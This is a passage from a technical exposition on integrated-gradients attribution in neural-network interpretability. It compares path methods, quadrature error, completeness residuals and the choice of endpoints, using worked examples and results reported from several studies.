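Marks and colleagues interpolate the activations instead of the inputs. Let h be the full set of activations in a layer, including component a. The network runs on the clean prompt up to that layer. The researcher then overwrites h with a blend of its clean and counterfactual values and lets the later layers recompute. The score of component a is

(a(x) − a(x′)) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂a (x | h ← h(x′) + α(h(x) − h(x′))) dα.

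This treats the layer as though it were the network's input. Each activation now changes at a constant rate by construction, so we can take its total change outside the integral without the error that this causes in IG-inputs.

Marks and colleagues' formula shows only *a* changing along the path, so it is unclear whether the rest of the layer changes with it. If all of a layer's components change together, their scores sum to the effect of replacing the whole layer, but if each changes alone, each score is a separate effect and the sum has no special meaning.

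Their account of the computation required implies that the components move together. They state that the method can process any number of components in parallel as long as none depends on another, and that the extra computation it needs over attribution patching grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. Layer width is not a factor. It would be if each component moved alone, because each component's gradient would have to come from a separate run in which only that component had changed.

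The total is therefore m(x) − m(x | h ← h(x′)), the removal effect of the entire layer. For the residual stream at all token positions, the total equals m(x) − m(x′), because replacing the whole stream turns the rest of the clean run into the counterfactual run. For the neurons of one layer, the total is the effect of patching all those neurons at once while the residual stream around them keeps its clean values.

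Marks and colleagues mostly score features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a small number of directions. They keep the remainder as an error term and score that too. The features and error add up to the original activation, so the total is correct only if both are counted. The error accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, but its share of the attribution can be larger or smaller.

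Researchers can partly choose how many components to interpolate at once. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and neurons of the same layer run in parallel, so neither affects the other. A researcher could interpolate both in one run, and the scores would then sum to the effect of replacing both. Separate runs would give two totals that need not add up to this joint effect.

With n steps, IG-activations needs n backward passes for each layer or other group of components interpolated together. For a model with six layers and three groups per layer, ten steps require 180 backward passes with IG-activations and ten with IG-inputs. Marks and colleagues accept the extra passes because their models are small.

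Some published formulas sum n gradients without dividing by n. Marks and colleagues print a sum over ten gradients this way, and the appendix by Arora and colleagues omits the division for both IG-inputs and IG-activations. The omission does not affect the ranking of components, but implementing the formulas as printed would make each score n times too large, so the scores would add up to n times the true change.

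### The single-component path and the interchange effect

Now let only one component move. The prompt stays clean, and so does every activation that does not depend on a. The score is

(a(x) − a(x′)) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂a (x | a ← a(x′) + α(a(x) − a(x′))) dα,

with the dot as in attribution patching.

This score equals the removal effect. By completeness, it is the difference between the metric's values at the two ends of the path. At α = 1 the component has its own clean value, so the overwriting changes nothing and the metric is m(x). At α = 0 it has its counterfactual value, so the metric is m(x | a ← a(x′)). The score is therefore

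m(x) − m(x | a ← a(x′)).

Integrating along the same path in the counterfactual run gives m(x′ | a ← a(x)) − m(x′), the restoration effect. The only requirement beyond those for completeness is that the path runs between the same two activations that the experiment exchanges, with the rest of the network in the same run as in the experiment. A path that starts from zero gives the effect of setting the component to zero, which may be quite different. When the endpoints match, the only remaining error is quadrature error, the difference between the integral and the finite sum that approximates it.

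The average-slope calculation for the sigmoid in the first section is a case of this identity.

There is no point in using the single-component path to compute the effect, because it takes n backward passes to approximate a number that one forward pass measures exactly, once the activations and the clean metric are in memory. The path is still useful for explaining other methods' errors. Attribution patching uses the gradient at the clean end of this path, so its error comes entirely from curvature along the path. IG-activations averages over the right interval for each component, but its gradients come from runs in which the neighbouring components have changed too. Conductance and IG-inputs differ further from the single-component path, because everything else that depends on the prompt changes along with the component.

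Integrated gradients can also divide up an effect that patching measures only as a whole. An attention head's output is a vector, and a forward pass gives one number for the effect of replacing all of it. The integral gives each coordinate a share of that number without extra computation. IG-activations does the same calculation with an entire layer as the vector, so its total is the layer's interchange effect. A single neuron's share of that total need not equal the neuron's own interchange effect.

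Some published formulas describe a single-component path, but the computation almost certainly uses a joint one. Arora and colleagues define IG-activations by intervening on one component at a time, but they report using ten backward passes. Moving each neuron alone would take ten passes per neuron. They build on code from Marks and colleagues, whose stated compute requirements imply that a layer's components are moved together.

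### The four methods compared

The last column of the table gives the compute needed to score all 655,360 neuron activations in pythia-1b on a five-token prompt, using ten steps. The figure for IG-activations applies when the neurons within each of the 16 layers move together.

| Method | What moves | What stays fixed | Sum of scores over a layer | Backward passes | Pythia-1b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
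| Conductance | The input, and every component that responds to it | Only the weights | m(x) − m(x′), if nothing bypasses the layer | n | 10 |
| IG-inputs | The same | The same | No fixed total | n | 10 |
| IG-activations | One layer's components together, and whatever depends on them | The prompt and everything that does not depend on the layer | The interchange effect of the whole layer | n per layer | 160 |
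| Single-component IG | One component, and whatever depends on it | The prompt and everything that does not depend on the component | No fixed total; each score is that component's interchange effect | n per component | 6,553,600 |

When the metric is linear in a layer's activations, all four methods give the same scores, because the gradient is constant and only the activation differences matter. The scores differ when components interact. Suppose a layer has two components, y₁ = x and y₂ = x², and the metric is their product. As x goes from 0 to 1, both components and the metric go from 0 to 1.

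| Method | Score of y₁ | Score of y₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Single-component IG, clean run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Single-component IG, counterfactual run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conductances are the shares from the previous section for the curve x₂ = x₁², because the two activations follow that curve when x moves steadily. IG-activations replaces the curve with a straight line. The two bottom rows are the removal and restoration effects of an AND gate.

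Conductance therefore depends on how the components respond between the two prompts, even though an interchange experiment never uses those intermediate states. This matters most for a component whose value changes and then returns to where it started. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out that conductance's path through a hidden layer need not be monotone. For example, let y₁ = 4x(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, let y₂ = x, and let the metric again be their product. The metric is 0 at both ends, but the conductance of y₁ is −2/3 and that of y₂ is +2/3.

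But y₁ has the same activation in both runs, so its interchange effect is zero. IG-inputs, IG-activations and single-component IG correctly give it a score of zero because they all multiply by the activation difference. Arora and colleagues are right that IG-inputs mishandles uneven movement, but the correct path integral is not automatically a better estimate of an interchange effect. Conductance accounts for how a change in the input reached the output, and a component can take part in that even if swapping its endpoint values would not change the output.

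### Knowledge Neurons

An early and influential use of a path through activations came from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They wanted to find the neurons that express particular facts in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a blank, and used the probability of the correct answer as the metric. Each neuron received the score

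a(x) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂a (x | a ← α × a(x)) dα.

This is a single-component path with a baseline of zero. Arora and colleagues use the same formula for unpaired data. By the identity above, the score equals, up to quadrature error, m(x) − m(x | a ← 0), the probability lost when the neuron is set to zero. If an implementation scales all the neurons in a layer together to save compute, the scores become IG-activations with a zero baseline, and the identity holds only for the layer as a whole.

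Dai and colleagues kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across different phrasings of the same fact, and called them knowledge neurons. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31%. The zeroing result is weaker evidence because the scores already estimate the effect of setting each neuron to zero, so zeroing the neurons with the largest scores largely repeats the measurement. Doubling is a more independent test because it moves the activations outside the range used to compute the scores, which runs from zero to the original activation.

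In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the claim by applying the same procedure to grammar, including the agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "this book" and "these books". The procedure located neurons for these patterns much as it had for facts. Changing the neurons shifted the probabilities, but often not enough to change which answer was most likely. They concluded that describing such neurons as storing facts is at best an oversimplification, and that the patterns in these layers do not amount to knowledge.

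Their criticism concerns how to interpret the scores more than how to calculate them. A high score for "Dublin" shows that the probability of "Dublin" depends on the neuron's activation. But a neuron that promotes the names of capital cities in general could get the same score as a neuron specific to Ireland, and the calculation would not distinguish them with zero as the baseline and one word's probability as the metric.

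## Completeness errors from too few integration steps

All four methods approximate their integrals by quadrature, a weighted sum over a finite number of points along the path. Hanna and colleagues used five points, and Marks and colleagues used ten. Whether so few are enough depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the path.

### Four quadrature rules

Suppose we want the average of a function h(α) between α = 0 and α = 1. The three simplest rules divide the interval into n equal steps and average one value of h from each step. The left-endpoint rule uses the value at the start of each step, the right-endpoint rule the value at the end, and the midpoint rule the value in the middle. If α runs from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one and there is only one step, the right-endpoint rule is attribution patching with the clean gradient, and the left-endpoint rule is attribution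 patching with the counterfactual gradient.

The right-endpoint rule uses the value of h at the end of each step for the whole step. If h rises steadily with slope s, this overstates its average over a step of width 1/n by s/(2n). Over the whole interval, the error is about (h(1) − h(0))/(2n), so doubling the number of steps roughly halves it. The left-endpoint rule has about the same error with the opposite sign.

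Evaluating h at the midpoint of each step removes the error from a steady slope, because h is as far below the midpoint value in one half of the step as it is above it in the other. The remaining error comes from curvature and is about h″/(24n²), where h″ is the second derivative and n is the number of steps, so doubling n divides the error by about four. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) compares right-endpoint sums, whose error falls as 1/n, with randomly chosen points, whose typical error falls only as 1/√n.

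Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights, chosen so that an n-point sum is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1. F(x) = x⁴ shows the difference between the rules. Its integrated gradient from 0 to 1 is the average of 4α³ over that interval, which is exactly 1.

| Rule | Estimate with 2 points | Estimate with 10 points | Error on smooth functions |
|---|---|---|---|
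| Left endpoint | 0.25 | 0.81 | Falls as 1/n |
| Right endpoint | 2.25 | 1.21 | Falls as 1/n |
| Midpoint | 0.875 | 0.995 | Falls as 1/n² |
| Gauss–Legendre | 1 | 1 | Zero for polynomials of degree up to 2n − 1; falls exponentially for other analytic functions |

*A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a graph neural network designed around this property. The network, which processes nodes and the links between them, uses only polynomial operations. With four blocks, its output has degree at most 16, so the gradient along the path has degree at most 15 and eight Gauss–Legendre points are enough to integrate it exactly. The measured error fell to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic.

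A transformer contains softmaxes and other operations that are not polynomials, so no fixed number of points guarantees an exact answer. Exactness also made little practical difference in experiments on polynomial networks, where ordinary numerical IG picked out the nodes that mattered to the prediction almost as well as the exact method did.

### The residual is the error of the total

The completeness residual is the computed sum of the attributions minus the metric's actual difference between the endpoints. For a straight path, it equals the quadrature error of the total. To see this, let the rule use points α_k with weights w_k. The computed share of coordinate i is

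(x_i − x′_i) × Σ_k w_k ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α_k(x − x′)).

Now add up the shares of all coordinates and change the order of summation. As in the proof of completeness, the terms at each point α_k combine into g′(α_k), the slope of the output along the path. The computed total is therefore Σ_k w_k g′(α_k). The true total, F(x) − F(x′), is the integral of the same slope, so

residual = Σ_k w_k g′(α_k) − ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα.

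Feng and colleagues prove this for the right-endpoint rule, but the argument works for any rule that applies the same points and weights to every coordinate.

The residual is quick to compute because it requires the output only at the two ends of the path. For IG-activations, the total to compare against is the interchange effect of the whole layer, which takes one more forward pass to compute. IG-inputs has no fixed total to check against, and part of its error would remain however many steps it used. The residual is the sum of the errors in the coordinates' shares, so if only one coordinate changes along the path, the residual is exactly the error in that coordinate's share.

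### A sharp rise between the sample points

The error rates above apply once the steps are short enough to follow the curve. With fewer steps, the result can depend almost entirely on where the points fall. Suppose the output is σ(50(t − 0.5)), where σ is the sigmoid and t is a single component's activation, which moves from 0 to 1. The output rises from almost 0 to almost 1, so the correct score is 1. About 90% of the rise occurs between t = 0.44 and t = 0.56.

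Five midpoint steps sample t = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The slope is 12.5 at 0.5 and nearly zero at the other four points, so the estimate, which is the average slope, is 2.50. With four midpoint steps, the points nearest the rise are 0.375 and 0.625, one on each side, and the estimate drops to 0.05. With five right-endpoint steps, the nearest points are slightly closer, at 0.4 and 0.6, and the estimate is 0.13.

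| Steps | Right endpoint | Midpoint | Gauss–Legendre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2.50 | 3.56 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 1.80 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Adding a fifth midpoint step changes the error from −0.95 to +1.50, so adding steps can increase the error. Gauss–Legendre is the least accurate of the three at 20 points because it spaces its points most widely in the middle of the interval, where this function changes. Placing the same number of points where the gradient changes most may work better. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Singhi and Swain (2024) choose the points in advance by optimisation and report that this cuts the computation by up to a factor of four.

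Averaging over many prompts can also help. If the sharp rise occurs at a different place on each prompt's path, some estimates will be too high and others too low. If its position varies evenly over the width of one step, the average is correct even with five steps. This may partly explain why small step counts work tolerably in circuit studies, which usually average scores over a dataset. But the errors do not average out if the rise occurs at the same place on every prompt's path.

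### Errors that cancel, and errors that do not matter

In the one-component example, a researcher can detect each of these errors from the residual. With five midpoint steps, the residual is +1.50, so the researcher would know to distrust the score. Subtracting a second, identical component changes the output to σ(50(t₁ − 0.5)) − σ(50(t₂ − 0.5)). If both activations move from 0 to 1 together, the output is zero at both ends, and the correct shares are +1 and −1. Five midpoint steps give +2.50 and −2.50. These scores sum to zero, so the residual is zero even though both scores are wrong by 150%.

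The residual depends only on the slope of the output along the path, which here is zero at every point, but the individual gradients can still be large. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows a similar pattern in an image classifier, on a path from a black image to a photograph. The output hardly changed over roughly the last 70% of the path, but the gradients with respect to the pixels remained high. Errors in summing those gradients would show up in the residual only to the extent that they didn't cancel each other out.

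The residual can also be large when the ranking is correct. Let the output be σ(50(z − 0.5)), where z = 0.7t₁ + 0.3t₂ and both activations again move from 0 to 1. The correct shares are 0.7 and 0.3. Five midpoint steps give 1.75 and 0.75, so the residual is again +1.50, but the ratio between the shares is correct. Both gradients contain the same steep sigmoid derivative, so sampling it poorly inflates both shares by the same factor.

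A large residual means that at least some scores are inaccurate, since the absolute errors must add up to at least the size of the residual. It doesn't show which scores are wrong or whether their order has changed. A small residual doesn't mean that the individual scores are accurate, because errors of any size can cancel.

### Step counts used in practice

In an early study of the problem, *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) applied IG to the inputs of language models and measured the gap between the theoretical and computed totals at each step count. They recommended choosing the number of steps separately for each input. In a related paper in Japanese, *Integrated Gradientsにおける理想の積分ステップ数はインスタンス毎に異なる* ("The ideal number of integration steps differs by instance"), they found that the usual settings used more steps than necessary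 on over half of the inputs and too few on some others.

Studies that attribute a model's output to its inputs often use hundreds of steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen, whose residual was more variable. Studies of internal components use far fewer. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used EAP-IG with ten right-endpoint steps to trace how a vector added to a model's activations makes it refuse or comply with requests.

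These counts are not directly comparable. A path between two matched prompts that differ in one word may be much shorter than a path from a blank baseline to a full sentence, and the gradient may change less along it. The acceptable error is also larger when a study only needs to find the most important connections than when the scores themselves are the result.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) includes a rare test of how a study's conclusion changes with the number of integration steps. The researchers used low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model, to train Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences. Only some of the resulting models could accurately report the preferences they had learned. The researchers asked whether these models used the same adapter weights for choosing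 and for reporting.

Atkinson and colleagues scored the adapter's outputs by scaling all of them from off to on in seven steps, using the midpoint rule. The metric was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full adapter's output distribution. The gradient of this divergence is zero when the adapter is fully on, which makes attribution patching fail with this metric, but the midpoint rule doesn't evaluate the gradient there. They calculated one set of scores for choosing and another for reporting. The cosine similarity between the two sets averaged 0.34 in the 32 accurate models and 0.08 in the 32 inaccurate ones.

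| Midpoint steps | Difference between the groups | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

Atkinson and colleagues conclude that the estimate stabilises by four steps. The accurate group scores higher at every step count, and the interval is clearly above zero from four steps on, so the claim that the groups differ looks safe. The size of the difference is less certain, because it fell slightly with each step added after the fourth and the table stops at seven. The intervals reflect variation between the models, not quadrature error, so they don't show where the estimate would settle.

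An unchanged result after adding steps doesn't show that the integration has converged. In the second and third rows, the difference stayed at 0.10 as the number of steps rose from two to three, but the next increase tripled it. A stable average similarity also doesn't show that each component's score is stable.

### When more steps do not remove the residual

For a smooth function, the residual goes to zero as the number of steps grows. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) found that this did not happen for OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, within the range tested. Each expert layer in such a model contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for every token, and only the few with the highest scores process it.

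Nguyen attributed the logit of each generated token to the input embeddings, using an all-zeros baseline and the right-endpoint rule. The residuals below are absolute values relative to the actual change in the logit, reported as medians over 60 questions. In one condition, the router chose experts again at each point on the path. In the other, Nguyen froze the routing, so the model used the experts chosen for the real input at every point.

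| Steps | Residual, routing recomputed | Residual, routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

The completeness proof assumes that the output is continuous, and recomputing the routing breaks this assumption. If the scores of two experts cross as the input moves along the path, the router replaces one expert with the other, and the output can jump. The jump changes the output but doesn't contribute to the slope anywhere the slope exists.

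For example, suppose the output is α for the first half of the path and α + 1 for the second half. It changes by 2 in total, but its slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump. Every quadrature rule that avoids the jump gives a total of 1, however many steps it uses. As the number of steps grows, the residual converges to the size of the jump, or to the sum of the jumps if there are several.

This explains a residual that levels off above zero, but not one that goes from 56% to 121% and back to 47%. Such swings look more like the sigmoid example, where the steps are too long to follow a steep gradient. Both kinds of error were probably present. Nguyen reports that the two were clearly distinguishable on some other mixture-of-experts architectures, where the residual settled at a stable level with recomputed routing and was close to zero with frozen routing.

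Freezing the routing removes the jumps because the same experts remain in use and only their weights in the mixture vary, so the proof applies again. In OLMoE, freezing lowered the residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. The remaining residual may be ordinary quadrature error, which was still falling, though rounding may also contribute because the model ran in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits. On a masked-diffusion model, which fills in a sequence in an order that Nguyen held fixed, the residual was still 13% after 2,048 steps.

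But freezing also makes the scores add up to the change in the output of a modified network, one that always uses the experts chosen for the real input. In an ordinary interchange experiment, the routers in later layers select experts again after the researcher replaces an activation. If the replacement matters mainly because it sends a token to a different expert, the measured effect includes that switch, but gradients miss it whether or not the routing is frozen.

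Nguyen also tested whether a large residual meant a bad ranking. Removing input tokens in order of their scores lowered the logit faster than removing them in random order for 91% of targets. When tokens were added back instead, score order beat random order for 78%. Residual size correlated only weakly with ranking performance in the two tests (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22). This fits the example of a factor that inflates all scores equally. However, random order is easy to beat, and the result does not show that the scores themselves were accurate.

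### Doubling the number of steps

Since the residual measures only the error in the total, the individual scores should be checked too. The simplest way is to compute each component's score with n steps and again with 2n, then compare the two values. In the cancellation example, the residual is zero at every step count, but the first component's score changes from 2.50 with five midpoint steps to 0.71 with ten, so the first doubling is enough to expose the problem. With twenty steps, the score is 0.99.

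Once the steps are short enough for the usual error rates to hold, comparing the results from n and 2n steps also estimates the remaining error. Doubling the number of steps divides the midpoint rule's error by four, so the remaining error is about a third of the difference between the two results. For x⁴, two steps give 0.875 and four give 0.96875. A third of the difference is 0.03125, which is exactly the remaining error. With the endpoint rules, the remaining error is about as large as the whole difference, but the second calculation can reuse the first n gradients. The midpoint rule can't reuse gradients when the number of steps doubles, but it can when the number triples.

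Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, used both checks on a weather-forecasting model. They attributed predictions to about 4.8 million input values, with the climatological average as the baseline. When they compared attributions at each step count with those at twice that count, the correlation was already high between four and eight steps. On 50 predictions with large forecast errors, four steps accounted for a median of 96% of the change in the output. The completeness error exceeded 5% on some predictions, a limit they take from Sundararajan and colleagues, so they recommend eight steps when a GPU is available.

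Lucatelli and colleagues also compared four steps with 64 for two forecasts of Hurricane Laura. Using 64 steps accounted for 99.99% of the change. The maps were nearly the same, and only two of the ten highest-ranked inputs to the temperature forecast had swapped places. A correlation can also miss errors, however, because it stays at 1 if every score changes by the same factor. Comparing the actual values would reveal such a change.

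Doubling the number of steps can also fail to expose an error. In the example with a jump, the score is 1 at every step count, so the calculation appears to have converged, and only the residual shows that half of the change is missing. The same happens if a rise is so narrow that both sets of points miss it. With σ(1000(t − 0.5)), four and eight midpoint steps both give a score of almost zero, but the residual is −1.

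If a second such component is subtracted, both scores come out as zero, although the correct values are +1 and −1. These scores pass both checks, because the residual is zero and doubling the number of steps does not change them. The error would eventually show up with more steps, but it shows up immediately when the interchange effect is measured, since setting the first component back to 0 lowers the output from 0 to −1.

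## How the endpoints of the path can determine the score

Even when the integral is accurate, the score depends on the two states at the ends of the path. If the interchange experiment swaps different states, adding steps makes the score a more precise estimate of something other than the interchange effect. Scores then vary with the difference between the endpoints instead of with the interchange effect, a pattern called endpoint tracking. This difference may be in the metric, where it fixes the sum of the scores, or in a component's activation, where it multiplies the component's average gradient.

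### A baseline that does not match the experiment

Suppose the metric is a₁ + a₂. In the counterfactual run, a₁ is 10 and a₂ is 0. In the clean run, a₁ is 11 and a₂ is 1. Swapping either activation between the runs, in either direction, changes the metric by 1, so both interchange effects are 1. IG with the counterfactual activations as its baseline also gives 1 for each. With a baseline of zero, it gives 11 for a₁ and 1 for a₂, so a₁ appears to matter eleven times as much as a₂.

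The gradient is 1 everywhere, so the integration is exact even with a single step, and the scores sum to 12, the clean metric minus its value at zero. The extra 10 in a₁'s score comes from the part of its activation that is the same in both runs, not from integration error. In the agreement task, a neuron that responds strongly to every noun and slightly more strongly to singular ones would behave like a₁.

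A zero baseline can also give a score of 0 to a component that has an effect. Suppose the metric includes a further term, −a₃, where a₃ is 0 in the clean run and 1 in the counterfactual run. Putting the counterfactual value into the clean run lowers the metric by 1, so the component's interchange effect is 1. But its zero-baseline score is 0, because its clean activation already equals the baseline. In general, if the metric is linear in a component with slope s, the zero-baseline score equals the interchange effect plus s × a(x′), where a(x′) is the component's counterfactual activation.

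An early experiment may contain a mismatch of this kind. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters in an image classifier one at a time and compared the drop in the output with several scores. Conductance, which measures change from a baseline image, had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop. Gradient times activation, the first-order estimate of setting a filter to zero, had a correlation of 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues considered this an artefact, because switching off one filter at a time is much like computing a discrete gradient. Gradient times activation also had the advantage of matching endpoints, since switching off a filter moves it to zero rather than to its value on a baseline image.

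### Matched and mismatched scores in a model of the fly's visual system

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how much a mismatch matters in flyvis, a neural network modelled on the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion. Its wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between real neurons, and its developers trained the remaining parameters to estimate how an image is moving. The network has about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections. All the connections from one cell type to another share one trained scaling factor, which leaves 604 connection classes, few enough to measure the effect of replacing each one.

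Dhawan used ten trained versions of the network and two metrics. The first metric is the network's motion output in the true direction of a drifting striped pattern. The second is its output for reversed motion when the light and dark stripes also swap at every step. For each connection class, Dhawan either removed the signal or replaced it with the class's average signal over six movies of patterns moving in other directions (the held-out mean) or its frame-by-frame signal from the other metric's movie (the counterfactual). The measured effect is the loss in the metric as a fraction of its clean value. Because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable, Dhawan ran every intervention three times and took medians. The 20 classes with the largest effects were the same each time.

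The first-order score for removing a connection is w × ∂M/∂w, where M is the metric and w is the connection's strength. If a replacement signal r takes the connection's place, the estimate becomes

w × ∂M/∂w − r · ∂M/∂x,

where x is the input to the receiving neurons. The zero-aligned score leaves out the second term. For a₁ in the example above, the first term would be 11 and the second 10.

Dhawan also computed IG with 20 midpoint steps. The zero-aligned version scales all 604 strengths together from zero to their trained values. The matched version begins with every connection's signal replaced, then gradually shifts from the replacements to the real signals.

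The table compares these scores with the measured effects. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree over all 604 classes. AUROC is the probability that a class from the measured top 20 outranks one from the other 584, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column is the fraction of the measured top 20 that also appears in the score's top 20.

| Method | Scores built for | Measured replacement | Spearman, first metric | Spearman, second metric | AUROC | Top-20 overlap |
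|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| Attribution patching | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| Attribution patching | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| Attribution patching | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
| Attribution patching | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |
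| IG | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
| IG | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| IG | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
| IG | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
| IG | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |

When the replacement was the held-out mean, matching the score to it raised attribution patching's Spearman correlation from 0.126 to 0.872, averaged over the two metrics. AUROC rose only from 0.933 to 0.970. A score built for the wrong replacement therefore still ranked most of the important connections near the top, but its ranking of all the connections was almost unrelated to their ranking by measured effect.

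Noise among the near-zero effects does not fully explain the low correlation. Many of the 604 effects are close to zero, and Dhawan does not interpret their order, but among the connections with the 100 largest effects, the correlation still rose from 0.132 with the mismatched score to 0.783 with the matched score. The high AUROC values can give too favorable an impression of both scores, since the mismatched score identified only about 10 of the measured top 20 connections and the matched score about 13.

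A poor choice of endpoints also made gradient methods appear to overlook inhibitory connections. In an earlier comparison, Dhawan replaced each signal with its average over the same movie that the network was processing. Inhibitory connections made up 56% of the important connections that zero-aligned scores missed for IG, and 63% for attribution patching. With held-out means and matched scores, the figures were 44% and 50%, close to inhibitory connections' 43–46% share of all important connections.

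Matching improved IG too, but attribution patching had the higher Spearman correlation in every matched comparison, even though it uses only one gradient. Dhawan points out that the matched IG path moves all 604 connections together, whereas the experiment replaces only one. Attribution patching takes its gradient in the intact network, where the other 603 connections are not replaced, as in the experiment. Most of IG's gradients come from networks in which every connection is partly replaced. Using too few steps is a less likely cause, because the median completeness residual was only 0.6% of the clean metric, though some errors may have cancelled out.

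*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses single-component paths instead of a joint path and gets the opposite result. It studies small transformers trained on correctly nested brackets of three kinds, and measures the effect of replacing one component with its mean. Attribution patching predicted these effects poorly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs. IG from the mean to the clean activation, using 32 points, had a correlation above 0.9995 in every run. This follows from the identity for single-component paths, so it doesn't show that IG would do as well on a joint path. Both methods used the right endpoints, but attribution patching failed because the metric curves between them.

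### Equal totals at every layer

If the path moves the whole residual stream, at every token position, from its counterfactual state to its clean one, completeness also makes the scores at every depth add up to the same total, m(x) − m(x′). In pythia-1b's agreement task, that total would be 3.48 − (−3.48) = 6.96 both before the first layer and after the last. A researcher therefore cannot find the layer that matters most by comparing the layers' totals.

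In an example network with three layers, the second layer squares its input and the other two copy theirs. The metric is the final value, and the network's input goes from 1 to 3.

| State | Counterfactual | Clean | Activation difference | Average gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| After layer 1 (copies) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| After layer 2 (squares) | 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
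| After layer 3 (copies) | 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Layer 2 does all the computation. Both factors change there, but their product stays at 8. Patching the entire state would also give 8 in every row. The scores therefore match the measured effects exactly, but they don't show which layer does the squaring.

How the total divides among token positions is more informative. The two agreement prompts differ only at the second token, "key" or "keys", so before the first layer that position receives the whole 6.96. After the last layer, the metric depends only on the fifth position, where the model predicts the verb, so that position receives the whole score. The score moves from the second position to the fifth at the layers that carry the number information across. Much of it should move at layer 13, where Yao and colleagues found the head that carries most of this information.

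Another option is to score what each layer adds to the stream, because completeness doesn't force those totals to be equal. Adding up the absolute values of the stream's scores also removes the constraint, but those totals are harder to interpret, because a layer whose positive and negative scores cancel more would get a larger total even if it didn't do more of the computation.

Comparisons between prompts depend on the metric in the same way. A pair whose metric differs by 10 contributes ten times as much to every layer's total as a pair whose metric differs by 1. Dividing by the metric difference puts the pairs on one scale, but the result is unstable when the difference is small. Dhawan had a similar problem when dividing effects by the clean metric. In six of the ten models, the second metric was at most about 2% of the first, which made some of the normalised effects unreliable.

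### The activation difference as a multiplier

IG-inputs and IG-activations both multiply a component's activation difference by an average gradient. If the average gradients are similar, the activation differences determine the ranking. Suppose three components change by 5, 1 and 0.2, and their average gradients are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0. The scores are 4.5, 1.1 and 0.2, and the ranking would be the same however these gradients were assigned to the components.

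This ranking can be right. With a linear metric, the interchange effect is also the activation difference times the gradient, so a component that changes more has a larger effect if the slopes are similar. But a large activation difference also magnifies errors in the gradient. For example, if a component changes by 100 and has no interchange effect, but its average gradient along a joint path is 0.05 instead of 0, it scores 5 and outranks a component whose true effect is 1.

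At the other extreme, IG-inputs must give zero to any component that has the same value at both ends of the path, such as 4x(1 − x) in the earlier comparison of methods. Zero was the correct interchange effect for that swap, but it can be wrong for another replacement. The metric in that example was the component times x, which is 0 in the clean run at x = 1. The component's mean over inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 2/3. Using that mean in the clean run raises the metric to 2/3, an effect that a score computed between the two original endpoints cannot measure.

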